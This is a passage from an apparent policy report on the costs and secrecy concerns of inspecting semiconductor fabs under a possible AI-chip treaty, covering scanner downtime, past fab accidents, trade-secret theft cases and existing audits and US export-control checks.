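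The formula also helps check the "cost per hour" figures that vendors quote when selling maintenance or monitoring. For an hour of downtime on one EUV scanner to lose a fab $1 million, for example, the fab would have to earn a margin of about $65,000 on every wafer, assuming each wafer passes through the scanner 15 times. The scanner would also have to be the bottleneck, and the fab would have to never make up the lost output. A vendor who doesn't state these assumptions has probably chosen the ones that give the largest figure.

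### The time it takes to restart

The hours in the formula should run from the last good wafer before the stop to the first good wafer after it. INFICON calls this "green-to-green" time. It includes the inspection, any cleaning or pumping down, the requalification tests, and any wait for a technician or a part.

A scanner that only pauses between wafers may need little or no requalification, but one that is opened needs more. Good figures for the time this takes are scarce. Edwards Vacuum, which makes vacuum pumps and sells a service for monitoring them, describes a fab with 75 process tools where a pump failure could stop a tool without warning. Each unexpected stop took 18 hours of maintenance, compared with 11.5 for a planned one, because of the extra cleaning, recovery and requalification. The fab estimated that these extra hours came to at least 500 a year, or about one unexpected stop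 per tool.

The machines in the Edwards case were not scanners, and Edwards published the case to win customers. Cutress gives an older comparison for EUV scanners, in which replacing a faulty mirror took 48 hours on one generation of machines and was expected to take 8 to 10 hours on the next, which had a more modular design. An inspector who only wanted to look inside would not need a new mirror, but engineers would still have to restore the vacuum and test the machine.

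McKinsey reports that a missing or delayed part can keep a tool down for up to six times as long as expected, and INFICON mentions a possible three-day wait. If opening a scanner means replacing seals or other parts, the operator should have them in stock before the inspectors arrive.

Long stops also do more damage than the total hours suggest. In INFICON's model, the extra irregularity that downtime adds to a tool's work is:

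availability × (1 − availability) × (average stop ÷ average processing time) × (1 + variation in stop length)

The last bracket uses the square of the coefficient of variation, which measures how much the stops differ in length. For the same total downtime, 12-hour stops add six times as much irregularity as two-hour stops, which seems to favour many short inspections.

But if each stop requires requalification, one long stop causes less downtime than several short ones. Six two-hour stops, each with 6.5 hours of recovery, keep the tool down for 51 hours, while a single 12-hour stop with one recovery takes 18.5. INFICON makes the same exception for maintenance, and advises fabs to group jobs only when that greatly reduces the total time. Inspectors should therefore keep visits short when the machine stays closed, and do all their work in one stop when they have to open it.

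### The same inspection at three different moments

Suppose inspectors want two hours with a bottleneck EUV scanner, either to read a serial number behind a panel or to see the inside. Seeing the inside would add 6.5 hours for recovery if Edwards' figure held for scanners. The table uses the loss of $261,000 an hour.

| The scanner when the inspectors arrive | Cost if it stays closed | Cost if they open it |
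|---|---|---|
| Processing wafers | $520,000 | $2.2 million |
| On standby | Nothing, if they finish before more wafers arrive | Up to $1.7 million |
| Already open for maintenance | Nothing | Nothing, unless they delay the work |

A bottleneck scanner still has some standby time, such as when a tool earlier in the line breaks down and no wafers reach the scanner. Inspectors could use this time to look behind the panel. Opening the machine is riskier because it may still be recovering when wafers arrive again.

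During maintenance, engineers have to clean and requalify the scanner whether or not inspectors are present, so an inspection adds a cost only if it delays them. Half an hour's delay would cost $130,000, so it would be worth agreeing beforehand where the inspectors will stand and how long they will have. Technicians could also attach sensors during maintenance, which would likewise add a cost only if it caused a delay. It would be worse if the operator skipped some maintenance to make time for the visit, because McKinsey estimates that an hour of planned maintenance saves three or four hours of unplanned work later.

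If a fab has ten scanners that are each available 90% of the time, an average of one is down at any moment. Inspectors willing to inspect any of them would rarely have to wait long for one to be down.

Inspectors might well care which machines they see and when, though, because a dishonest operator would know the maintenance schedule in advance. McKinsey says the best maintenance teams plan two weeks ahead and give at least ten days' notice. The operator could share its maintenance calendar and let the inspectors choose at the last minute which jobs to attend. They could also ask to attend some repairs after breakdowns, which the operator can't schedule. Inspectors would then stop a running scanner on demand only as a last resort, when they had a specific reason to suspect that machine.

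### Fabs that stopped by accident

Accidents have stopped fabs for much longer than any inspection would. The table gives the companies' announced figures, with approximate dollar conversions.

| Fab and date | Cause | Disruption | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, August 2018 | Malware | About three days | NT$2.6 billion ($85 million) |
| TSMC, January 2019 | Contaminated photoresist | Scrapped wafers | $550 million of revenue in the quarter |
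| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Power cut in a winter storm | More than a month | 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million) |
| Kioxia and Western Digital, early 2022 | Contaminated materials | Several weeks | About $200 million in charges at Western Digital alone |
| TSMC, January 2025 | Earthquake | Scrapped wafers | NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance |

The losses are not strictly comparable, because some are costs, one is revenue, and one is a loss after insurance payments. In the 2019 case, most of the revenue was delayed rather than lost, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expected to recover most of it in the next quarter. A fab with some spare capacity can evidently recover from a large accident, not just a short stop.

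Samsung's shutdown provides a rough check on the value of a wafer. The company told investors that the stoppage affected 71,000 wafers, so it lost about $4,000 to $5,000 per wafer. That is far below the $17,000 in the scanner example, as expected for a fab that makes older types of chip. An inspection regime that covered such fabs would cost less per stopped hour than one that covered only the newest fabs.

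The same case shows how long a restart can take. Samsung's production did not return to normal until about the end of March, even though the local utility warned the company before cutting the power and staff had time to protect the machines and the wafers. A sudden cut can be just as bad even if it is brief. In June 2019, the electricity failed for 13 minutes at the memory-chip fabs that Kioxia (then called Toshiba Memory) and Western Digital share in Yokkaichi, Japan. Western Digital said it lost about 6 exabytes (6 billion gigabytes) of flash memory, and the fabs needed about a month to recover. Using 13 minutes as the length of the stoppage in the loss formula would give a figure that is far too low.

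TSMC recovered quickly from a much stronger earthquake in April 2024. It had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours and reported no damage to its EUV scanners. It still lost about NT$3 billion, partly because it had to scrap wafers that were in the tools at the time. The formula leaves out such scrap, so an inspector who wants to stop a tool should let it finish the wafers inside first.

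In the 2019 photoresist case, the fab lost money even though its tools kept running. A supplier had delivered a batch of the light-sensitive film with an improperly treated component, which left an unwanted polymer in the material. TSMC noticed only when tests showed that too few chips were working. By then the film had ruined many wafers, at least 10,000 according to early press reports. The contamination at Kioxia and Western Digital also came from materials used in production, and Western Digital lost at least 6.5 exabytes of memory.

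A visitor in the aisle would have trouble causing similar damage, because the photoresist went directly onto every wafer. But if an inspector contaminated the inside of a tool and nobody noticed, the damage would likewise grow with each wafer that passed through until a test detected it. Requalifying a tool each time it is opened is expensive, but it limits this risk.

The accidents are a useful guide to the worst case, but they are almost no help in predicting the cost of an ordinary visit. An earthquake or a power cut hits every tool in the building at once, while inspectors would usually deal with one tool at a time. Companies also announce only the accidents that are large enough to matter to investors, so the average cost of the published cases is much higher than the average for all mishaps. The cheapest accident in the table cost nearly 40 times as much as opening a running scanner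 in the example above. An inspection could in principle cost even more than the worst of these accidents if it went wrong in a way that no fab has yet experienced.

The 2018 malware infection is the accident that an inspection could most easily repeat. TSMC said that staff made a mistake while installing software on a new tool, and that a virus spread when they connected the tool to the company's network. The virus reached fabs in several parts of Taiwan. The company had 80% of the affected tools running again after two days and the rest after three. An inspectorate's sensor or laptop could carry a virus into a fab in the same way, and the virus could stop hundreds of tools even if the inspection itself didn't require stopping any. Inspectors could avoid this by never connecting their equipment to the fab's network. For example, a sensor that clamps around a power cable can store its readings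 or send them over a separate line.

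## Trade-secret cases and what a fab has to hide

A fab's network also holds its most valuable secrets, so keeping inspectors' equipment off it would protect those secrets as well as production. As Diep Anh (2025) reports in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) developing one generation of memory-chip technology. South Korean prosecutors say that a researcher copied the essentials into a notebook, which ended up with a Chinese competitor. An idle bottleneck EUV scanner costs $261,000 an hour, so it would take almost six months of downtime to cost as much as Samsung spent.

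### What a process recipe contains

A recipe includes gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. Samsung's master document, the Process Recipe Plan, listed about 600 steps for making a memory chip, with the equipment and settings for each.

Engineers can't work out all these settings from theory. They have to run wafers, measure the results and try again. The steps also affect one another: if somebody makes a film slightly thinner, an etching step that used to stop in the right place may cut too deep. Among 600 steps there are about 180,000 pairs that could interact, although most don't. And each step has to work almost perfectly, because failures multiply:

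share of chips that work = (share that survive each step)^number of steps

If 99.9% of chips survive each of 600 steps, 55% work at the end. If 99.99% survive each step, 94% do. These figures assume that every step is equally reliable and that failures are independent. A competitor with the right tools but slightly wrong settings could easily end up with almost no working chips.

Trials are also slow. At three months per wafer, a team that waited for each result before starting the next trial would complete about 20 in five years. Fabs speed up learning by running trials in parallel and testing short stretches of the process. Even so, a finished recipe saves a thief years of failed attempts, though the thief still has to adjust the settings to different tools and materials and then test the result.

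Operators of older fabs would also have secrets to protect from inspectors. In 智慧財產及商業法院's *115年度刑營秘聲字第7號刑事裁定*, an order by Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, TSMC sought secrecy for documents about a 0.13-micron process, a size that leading chips passed more than 20 years ago. It argued that a competitor could still use the documents to copy TSMC's success and shorten its own learning curve.

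### Who owns the secrets, and who could see them

The table ranks six kinds of information, starting with the least sensitive. The order is a judgement, and operators might disagree about neighbouring rows.

| Information | What a walking visitor could see | What only data or documents would reveal | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building layout | Whatever is on the route | Exact dimensions and utility plans | Operator |
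| Tool models and counts | Most of them, unless someone covers the labels | Options fitted inside the tools | Operator, though each toolmaker knows what it sold |
| Throughput | A rough idea, from timing a tool or watching boxes | Accurate figures for each tool and product | Operator |
| Yield | Nothing, unless a screen shows it | All of it | Operator, often shared with the customer |
| Recipe settings | A few, if a tool's screen shows them | Nearly all of them | Operator, with some material from toolmakers |
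| Customers' designs | Almost nothing | The mask files, or a close study of the chips | Customer |

A leaked recipe could hurt the operator on every product that uses it, while a leaked design mainly hurts one customer. Designs still come last in the table because the operator has no right to disclose them. A fab that makes chips for competing companies needs all of them to trust it with their designs.

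Toolmakers' secrets raise the same problem of consent. In the court's *114年度民秘聲字第3號民事裁定*, Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools, listed engineering drawings of chamber parts, circuit designs and module test procedures among its secrets. Lam was suing a man in Taiwan over such files, and in May 2026 the judgment, *113年度民營訴字第20號民事判決*, ordered him to destroy the listed material and pay NT$3.3 million (about $105,000). An inspector who looked inside a Lam tool could see some of the same parts.

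TSMC's court filings support putting process data low in the table. According to the court's *114年度刑營秘聲字第6號刑事裁定*, the company asked to keep secret the material and thickness of a protective layer, the composition of cleaning solutions, and the quality indicators of its individual fabs, none of which a visitor in the aisle could see.

### What a competitor could learn by counting

Tool counts and throughput look harmless next to a recipe, but together they reveal more than either does alone. The formula for a fab's maximum output also works backwards:

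passes per wafer = scanners × wafers exposed per hour × hours run per day ÷ wafers finished per day

The invented fab has ten EUV scanners that each expose 150 wafers an hour. If an inspector learned that 1,440 wafers leave the fab each day and assumed that the scanners never stop, the formula would give 25 passes per wafer. From that number, the inspector could get some idea of how many layers the fab prints with EUV and whether it exposes some of them twice. Real scanners stop at times, so 25 would be an upper limit, but an inspector who also had the fab's utilization figures could make a good estimate.

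An outsider could also estimate a fab's costs from the same numbers. At ASML's average 2025 price of €237 million, ten scanners cost €2.37 billion, or €474 million a year over five years. At 1,440 wafers a day, that is about €900 a wafer. A fab that finished half as many wafers with the same scanners would pay €1,800. A customer could use such figures to judge how far the fab could lower its price, and a competitor could use them to judge which fab would suffer more in a price war.

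A competitor would also like to know how full the fab is. If it has no capacity to spare, its customers can't easily get more chips there, and the competitor can charge them more. If many tools are idle, the competitor should expect the fab to cut prices to attract work.

Even the speed of a single scanner reveals a little of the recipe. A larger dose of light slows the scanner, so an inspector who timed the wafers with a watch could guess whether the dose was high or low. A sensor on the power cable might do this more accurately and for weeks at a time.

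Some of this information already circulates, as Chen's estimate of scanner output shows. A tool count also goes out of date as the fab buys more machines, whereas a recipe for an old process can stay valuable for decades. An operator could reasonably give inspectors the count in confidence and still refuse to show them the process data.

### The photographs of TSMC's files

In the best-documented recent theft, the thieves did not need to enter a cleanroom. Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent makes chip tools. Prosecutors said Chen wanted information about etching for TSMC's 2-nanometre process so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC.

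The news site Domino Theory, drawing on the court's summary of the facts, describes how the information left TSMC. In August 2023, Chen Li-ming met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a secret file on a work laptop and let Chen photograph it with a phone. In May 2025, Ko Yi-ping opened another file at a private home, over a remote connection, and Chen Li-ming photographed that too. A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files about the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre.

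TSMC noticed unusual access to its files and filed a complaint on July 8, 2025, almost two years after the meeting at headquarters, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). TSMC told the court that the secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary.

The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted all four engineers in April 2026. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two engineers' appeals on July 30, Focus Taiwan reported in *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Chen Li-ming's ten-year sentence and Chen Wei-chieh's six-year sentence are now final. Wu got three years and Ko got two. Both had confessed and obtained TSMC's forgiveness, and neither appealed.

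Tokyo Electron Taiwan received a suspended fine of NT$150 million ($4.8 million), on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. One of its employees, Lu Yi-yin, received a ten-month suspended sentence for deleting some of the photographs and was still appealing in July.

Chen Li-ming was a visitor when he took the first photographs. He got more from a meeting room than he could have by walking around the fab, because an employee opened the file for him. Operators would need equally strict rules for the cleanroom and for the offices where inspectors read records and meet staff, even if they worry most about inspectors in the cleanroom.

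### Six hundred steps in a notebook

The Samsung researcher wrote out the key information from the Process Recipe Plan by hand, expecting Samsung's security staff to notice copied files or photographs. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) dates the theft to September 2016, shortly after the founding of CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM (a computer's main working memory). The notes filled 12 notebook pages, with about 50 steps on each. Samsung had issued the notebook, which made it look less suspicious.

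The researcher later gave the notebook to a former Samsung director who had become CXMT's head of development. Prosecutors found a 98.2% match when they compared CXMT's materials with Samsung's. They estimated that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won ($3.4 billion) in sales in 2024 alone.

The loss estimate is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how CXMT would have done without the notebook. The company also bought patents that came from the German memory maker Qimonda and hired people from several competitors. The origin of CXMT's process is less in doubt. A former Samsung manager admitted on appeal that the process had been Samsung's, according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026).

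That manager, Jeon, received seven years in prison in April 2026. The appeal court reduced the sentence to five years in October (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*). The Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports that another former manager, Kim, received six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won ($145,000) in a related case. The researcher who filled the notebook was still in China in December 2025, out of reach of the Korean courts.

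SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean competitor in memory chips, lost documents through its office in China. Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026) describes how a former employee took them, and Baek's *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (2026) reports the appeal. The next table compares this case with one at the American memory maker Micron, described by Son and colleagues, and three at ASML.

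| Owner | What was taken | By whom and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Technical documents | An employee seeking a job at a Huawei subsidiary downloaded them from an internal server, then printed or photographed them | 18 months in prison, upheld in August 2026 |
| Micron | About 900 documents on DRAM | An employee in Taiwan saved them to a USB drive and a cloud account before leaving for a local chipmaker, UMC | UMC paid a $60 million fine; a US court acquitted its Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua |
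| ASML | Source code for software that improves chip patterns | Employees in California took it to a start-up, XTAL | A court awarded ASML $845 million in 2019, but XTAL was bankrupt |
| ASML | Data about its technology | An employee in China; ASML disclosed the theft in 2023 | No penalty announced |
| ASML | Technical files | A Russian engineer who had worked there shared them with a contact in Russia | A Dutch court imposed three years in prison in July 2025 |

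CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in early 2026, according to Son and colleagues, while the Korean cases were still going through the courts. A fab insuring against a leak by an inspector would need cover for losses on that scale, and might wait a decade to find out whether it had a claim.

### Are inspectors less dangerous than employees?

Nearly all the thieves in these cases worked for the company whose secrets they took, or had help from somebody who did. This is only weak evidence that an escorted inspector is a minor risk, because employees have far more opportunities to steal. Suppose that in one year a fab's 3,000 employees each work 1,800 hours, and two inspectors each spend 60 hours there. If both groups stole secrets at the same rate per hour, inspectors would commit one theft for every 45,000 by employees.

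Known cases are also the ones that somebody detected. TSMC caught its engineers by monitoring access to files, and TechSpot notes that monitoring systems more easily flag copied files and photographed screens. A visitor who simply remembers what was on a wall or a screen leaves no such trace. The chance of finding no cases at all is:

chance of no detections = (1 − chance of detecting each theft)^number of thefts

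If fabs detected one in 100 thefts by visitors, about 300 such thefts could have happened before having no known cases became unlikely (less than a 5% chance). Low-tech thefts can stay hidden for years. In the notebook case, the Korean investigation began in January 2024, more than seven years after the researcher copied the plan.

There is also some evidence that outsiders leak trade secrets. Son and colleagues mention that in 2012, employees of testing-equipment suppliers leaked screen technology from Samsung and LG Display to Chinese companies. Diep Anh reports that CXMT obtained some of SK Hynix's process technology through a subcontractor in 2020. Suppliers' engineers often work inside their customers' plants, so they are probably a better comparison for inspectors than journalists on a tour.

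The limited view from the aisle is a better reason to think inspectors less dangerous than employees. If the screens are covered and inspectors stay in the aisle, even a professional spy among them could not read the gas flow ratio in a closed chamber.

Banning cameras and paper fails once inspectors read process documents. An inspector who memorized 50 steps, or one page of the researcher's notebook, on each visit would have the whole plan after 12 visits. Inspectors who only need to count wafers should therefore get logs with the recipe columns removed, rather than full logs that they promise not to copy.

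A government could also prepare its inspectors much better than a company prepares an ordinary visitor. It could tell them which details its own chipmakers were missing, send different people to look at the same tool, and compare their notes. A state might plausibly take such trouble. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) describes a case in which a former deputy manager allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. Prosecutors say the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network linked to the Chinese military.

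Such a government might already have part of what it wanted, such as a stolen recipe. A recipe works best on the tools it was written for, so a list of the fab's tool models would be more useful to that government than to an ordinary competitor. An operator can't tell what inspectors' governments already know, so it's hard to say in advance that any particular detail is harmless.

Inspectors could also help recruit insiders. The researcher who copied Samsung's plan later hired for CXMT, looking for engineers who had problems at Samsung and for retired experts who had gone into teaching. An inspector who interviewed staff could learn who was unhappy, who was short of money and who knew which part of the process. The operator could ask for a manager to be present, but employees would then be less willing to report cheating. One compromise would be to let inspectors choose whom to interview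 but have people from two rival countries conduct each interview together.

Courts already let outsiders see trade secrets under restrictions. The TSMC orders allow the defendants' lawyers to use the protected documents only for the lawsuit and to show them only to people bound by the same order. Inspectors could sign similar terms, though governments would have to reconcile these with their legal limits on showing technology to foreigners. The terms would also be harder to enforce, because a Taiwanese court can punish a Taiwanese lawyer who breaks such an order but would have little power over an inspector who had gone home to a government that wanted the information.

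*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes using neutral third parties and privacy-preserving data sharing to get around the industry's secrecy. A neutral body could, for example, read a fab's full logs and tell the other governments only whether the declared number of wafers was correct. Its staff would then become targets for bribery, and TSMC's experience with the borrowed password suggests that the body would have to monitor its own computers as closely as a chipmaker does.

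## Audits and government checks that fabs already accept

Customers' auditors, safety officials, security evaluators and export-control officers already inspect fabs, so a neutral body would not be the first outsider to read a fab's records. The terms of these visits show what operators will tolerate and what they expect in return.

### Quality, safety and security auditors

Carmakers want proof that a fab controls its process before they trust its chips. Many fabs therefore hold a certificate under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality standard. The certificate lasts three years, but it stays valid only if auditors return at least once a year. At a large site they stay for several days, walk the production line, and examine records of measurements, faults and repairs. Large customers also send their own auditors, under contracts that companies rarely publish.

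A fab can show a customer the history of that customer's wafers and hide the history of other customers' wafers. Treaty inspectors could not accept that limit if they had to count all the AI chips a fab makes.

The terms for workplace-safety inspections are easier to find because they are set by law. In the United States, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can arrive without warning, though the operator can insist on a warrant. They may take photographs and air samples and question employees in private. If the operator identifies an area that contains trade secrets, the agency must normally label its photographs and notes from that area as confidential. An official who discloses a trade secret can be imprisoned for up to a year and lose their job. Inspections follow no fixed schedule, and many workplaces go years without one.

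Environmental inspectors check exhaust treatment, chemical storage and wastewater, so they can do much of their work outside the cleanroom. US policy is to fully evaluate each major source of air pollution about every two years, but not every fab counts as one.

Makers of chips for bank cards and passports accept stricter visits, usually under an international security scheme called Common Criteria. Evaluators look at fences, door controls and locked stores, and check that the site can account for its wafers, including rejects, which a thief could study or sell. In Germany's version, a site certificate is valid for two years.

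The smart-card evaluation is the commercial audit most like a treaty inspection, because both depend on accounting for every wafer. But the smart-card evaluator looks for weaknesses a thief could use, which the operator also wants to find. A treaty inspector would have to consider that the operator might be hiding wafers.

| Visitor | Usual frequency | Main areas | What the fab gains |
|---|---|---|---|
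| Quality auditor | At least yearly | Production line and its records | Sales to carmakers |
| Safety inspector | No fixed schedule | Anywhere that employees work | Nothing, but the visit is compulsory |
| Environmental inspector | About every two years at major sources | Exhaust, chemicals and waste water | It keeps its permits |
| Smart-card evaluator | About every two years | Entrances, stores and wafer records | Sales of secure chips |

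### End-use checks

American officials also visit fabs abroad to check on tools exported from the United States. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced tools to China, and the licence may restrict where a tool is installed and what it is used to make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, sends officers to check whether the buyer complies.

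GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes checks made after a shipment. An officer inspects the item, or the records of what became of it, and confirms that it is at the right site and being used as the licence states. Officers also record evasive answers. At a fab, finding a tool and reading its label would probably take a short walk through the cleanroom, and the tool could keep running.

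Some licences are harder to check. GAO's example is a licence that forbids a fab to use a tool for chips with features below a certain size. The officer would have to read production records or examine a chip, as would a treaty inspector who has to find out which chips a fab makes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. These totals cover all controlled products, of which chip tools are only a small part. GAO found that 903 of the 1,466 licences for chip equipment and materials approved for China from 2002 to 2007 required a later check, but the Commerce Department did not let GAO publish how many checks officers made.

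The next table uses figures for mainland China and Hong Kong from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

The jump in 2023 followed a change in the penalty for refusing checks. Before October 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years, a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The checks that the audit counts for 2021 and 2022 were presumably in Hong Kong. BIS then announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork, if a government blocked a check of that company for 60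 days, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. After 60 more days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. Officers completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year.

The Chinese government had blocked access, but Chinese companies would now bear the consequences. This probably gave the companies a reason to press for access, and it shows that even a rival state's officials can get into a company's factories if the company needs something from them.

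The inspector general found that 99 of the 642 checks in the table were still open in the bureau's computer system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and managers learned this only from the audit. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although staff are supposed to submit a favourable result for closure within 10 days and an unfavourable one within five. In 13 cases, staff had not added companies with unsatisfactory results to a watch list. A treaty inspectorate could also waste a good deal of cleanroom access if it failed to process and act on its results.

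### Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

A fab that imports American tools and spare parts all year would need many licences. To avoid this, the United States created the validated end-user programme in 2007. It let approved companies in China import listed items without individual licences, in return for continuing oversight. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, SK Hynix joined in 2010 and Samsung in 2013. TSMC's fab in Nanjing had the same status.

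Applicants had to agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials, according to a copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules at CustomsMobile. The rules also require them to use the items only for civilian purposes and at facilities they control, and to open the related records on request. The bureau's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) adds that participants needed plans for protecting technology and advance US approval of their customers, which gives a foreign government oversight of an operator's sales as well as access to its site.

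Most of the oversight consisted of reviewing documents and data. GAO describes a review of each company every six months, based on the company's own reports, public data and intelligence. A second six-monthly review, starting after the first shipment, added data from customs and exporters. A committee from several US departments could then decide to send someone to the site. The terms given to each company could also restrict the type of chip it made with the imported tools, and an AI-chip agreement might do something similar.

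The United States and China took more than a year to agree on the visits. In October 2007, China barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. In March 2008, the US export control officer in Beijing told GAO that it was unclear how a review would work because she knew of no procedures for one. GAO later recorded that the governments reached an agreement in January 2009 and that officials then said reviews had begun.

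That agreement is classified, so outsiders know only that the two governments found terms they could both accept. It may well specify how much notice a fab gets, whether officials enter the cleanroom and what they may photograph, which would be useful to know when drafting a treaty.

The United States ended validated end-user status for the Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) revoked the status of Samsung, SK Hynix and the former Intel plant in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought, effective December 31. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's Nanjing fab would also lose its status.

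BIS expected the three removals to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. It estimated that each would take 29.7 minutes, which adds up to 495 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year. The delay would cost far more than the paperwork, because BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence in 2025, and a fab that needs a replacement part can't leave a bottleneck tool idle for two months.

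The companies avoided most of this. The United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Cao (2025) reported in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* that TSMC's Nanjing fab also received one, so its suppliers did not have to apply separately.

The annual licences give the US government more control than the old programme did. They limit quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), and the companies must renegotiate them each year. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would license existing operations but not larger capacity or newer technology. The United States can therefore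 limit what these fabs make largely by controlling what they buy, which takes fewer visits than counting what they produce.

SK Hynix tested the limit in 2026, when its subsidiary Solidigm sought approval for tools to fill empty cleanroom space in Dalian. Solidigm argued that the extra income would help pay for two New York plants costing about $45 billion. AsiaOne reported that its executives had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since August without getting approval. By December, Solidigm had dropped the New York plants, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

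When BIS ended the programme, it called it a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It did not accuse any of these companies of breaking the terms. Samsung and SK Hynix had accepted oversight for more than a decade and still lost the privilege they got in exchange. Operators asked to admit treaty inspectors would have good reason to want the benefits they receive in return written into the treaty, so that one government could not cancel them by changing a rule.

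### Two disputes over information

Companies have resisted requests for data more openly than they have resisted visits. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to fill out a questionnaire, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021). The department asked chipmakers for their inventories, order backlogs, delivery times and spare capacity, and for the three largest customers for each product, with the share of that product's sales going to each. It did not ask about recipes or yields.

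Chipmakers objected most to naming their customers. TSMC said it would not hand over confidential client information, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021). SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) reported that Taiwan's economics ministry said the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent, and that an opposition politician asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it answered everything.

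The US government let companies mark answers as business secrets and promised to publish only a version without them. Answering was voluntary, but the technology site Verdict reported that the White House would consider using a Cold War-era law to compel answers from companies that did not reply within 45 days.

Most companies eventually answered, though not every question. TSMC said its submission contained no data about specific customers. The Commerce Department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported more than 150 responses, including from nearly all the major chipmakers, and said officials would go back to companies whose answers were less complete than others'. The department still learned what it most wanted to know. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five, and the main bottleneck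 was fab capacity.

Totals and medians were enough to study a shortage, but they would be less useful for detecting cheating. An inspector who suspected a fab of making forbidden chips for one customer would need that customer's orders, the kind of data TSMC withheld.

The second dispute was over subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for making chips in the United States. The Commerce Department published the conditions in early 2023. Applicants had to submit detailed financial forecasts, including capacity, utilization, yield and the price of each type of wafer. Those asking for more than $150 million had to share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government. The department also favoured applicants that would give US defence and security agencies access to their production, which critics in South Korea feared would mean opening the fabs themselves.

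South Korean officials complained that the conditions could expose business secrets, and TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, called some of them unacceptable. The department replied that it would protect confidential information and negotiate terms with each company. In late 2024, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix signed final agreements worth up to $6.6 billion, $4.7 billion and $458 million respectively. The companies evidently found terms they could accept for awards of that size, but the data they supplied is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much either side conceded.

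Since then, the United States has required fabs to disclose some information about their customers. A January 2025 rule covers processors and similar chips made with 16/14-nanometre or finer processes. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains that fabs must vet the companies that design such chips and report on them to BIS. To export a chip without a licence, the fab also needs an approved source, such as an authorized designer or packaging company, to state the chip's performance. The rule followed the discovery that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

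In November 2026, the US government sharply narrowed a fast track for chips that pass through approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

TSMC would not name its customers in a voluntary survey, but fabs now report on some customers because they could lose export sales if they didn't. Treaty inspectors might be able to use part of these reports, because they already link advanced chips to the companies that designed them. But the fabs give the reports to one government, which most fabs regard as friendly, and they might object much more strongly if a Chinese official were going to read them.

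### When looking counts as exporting

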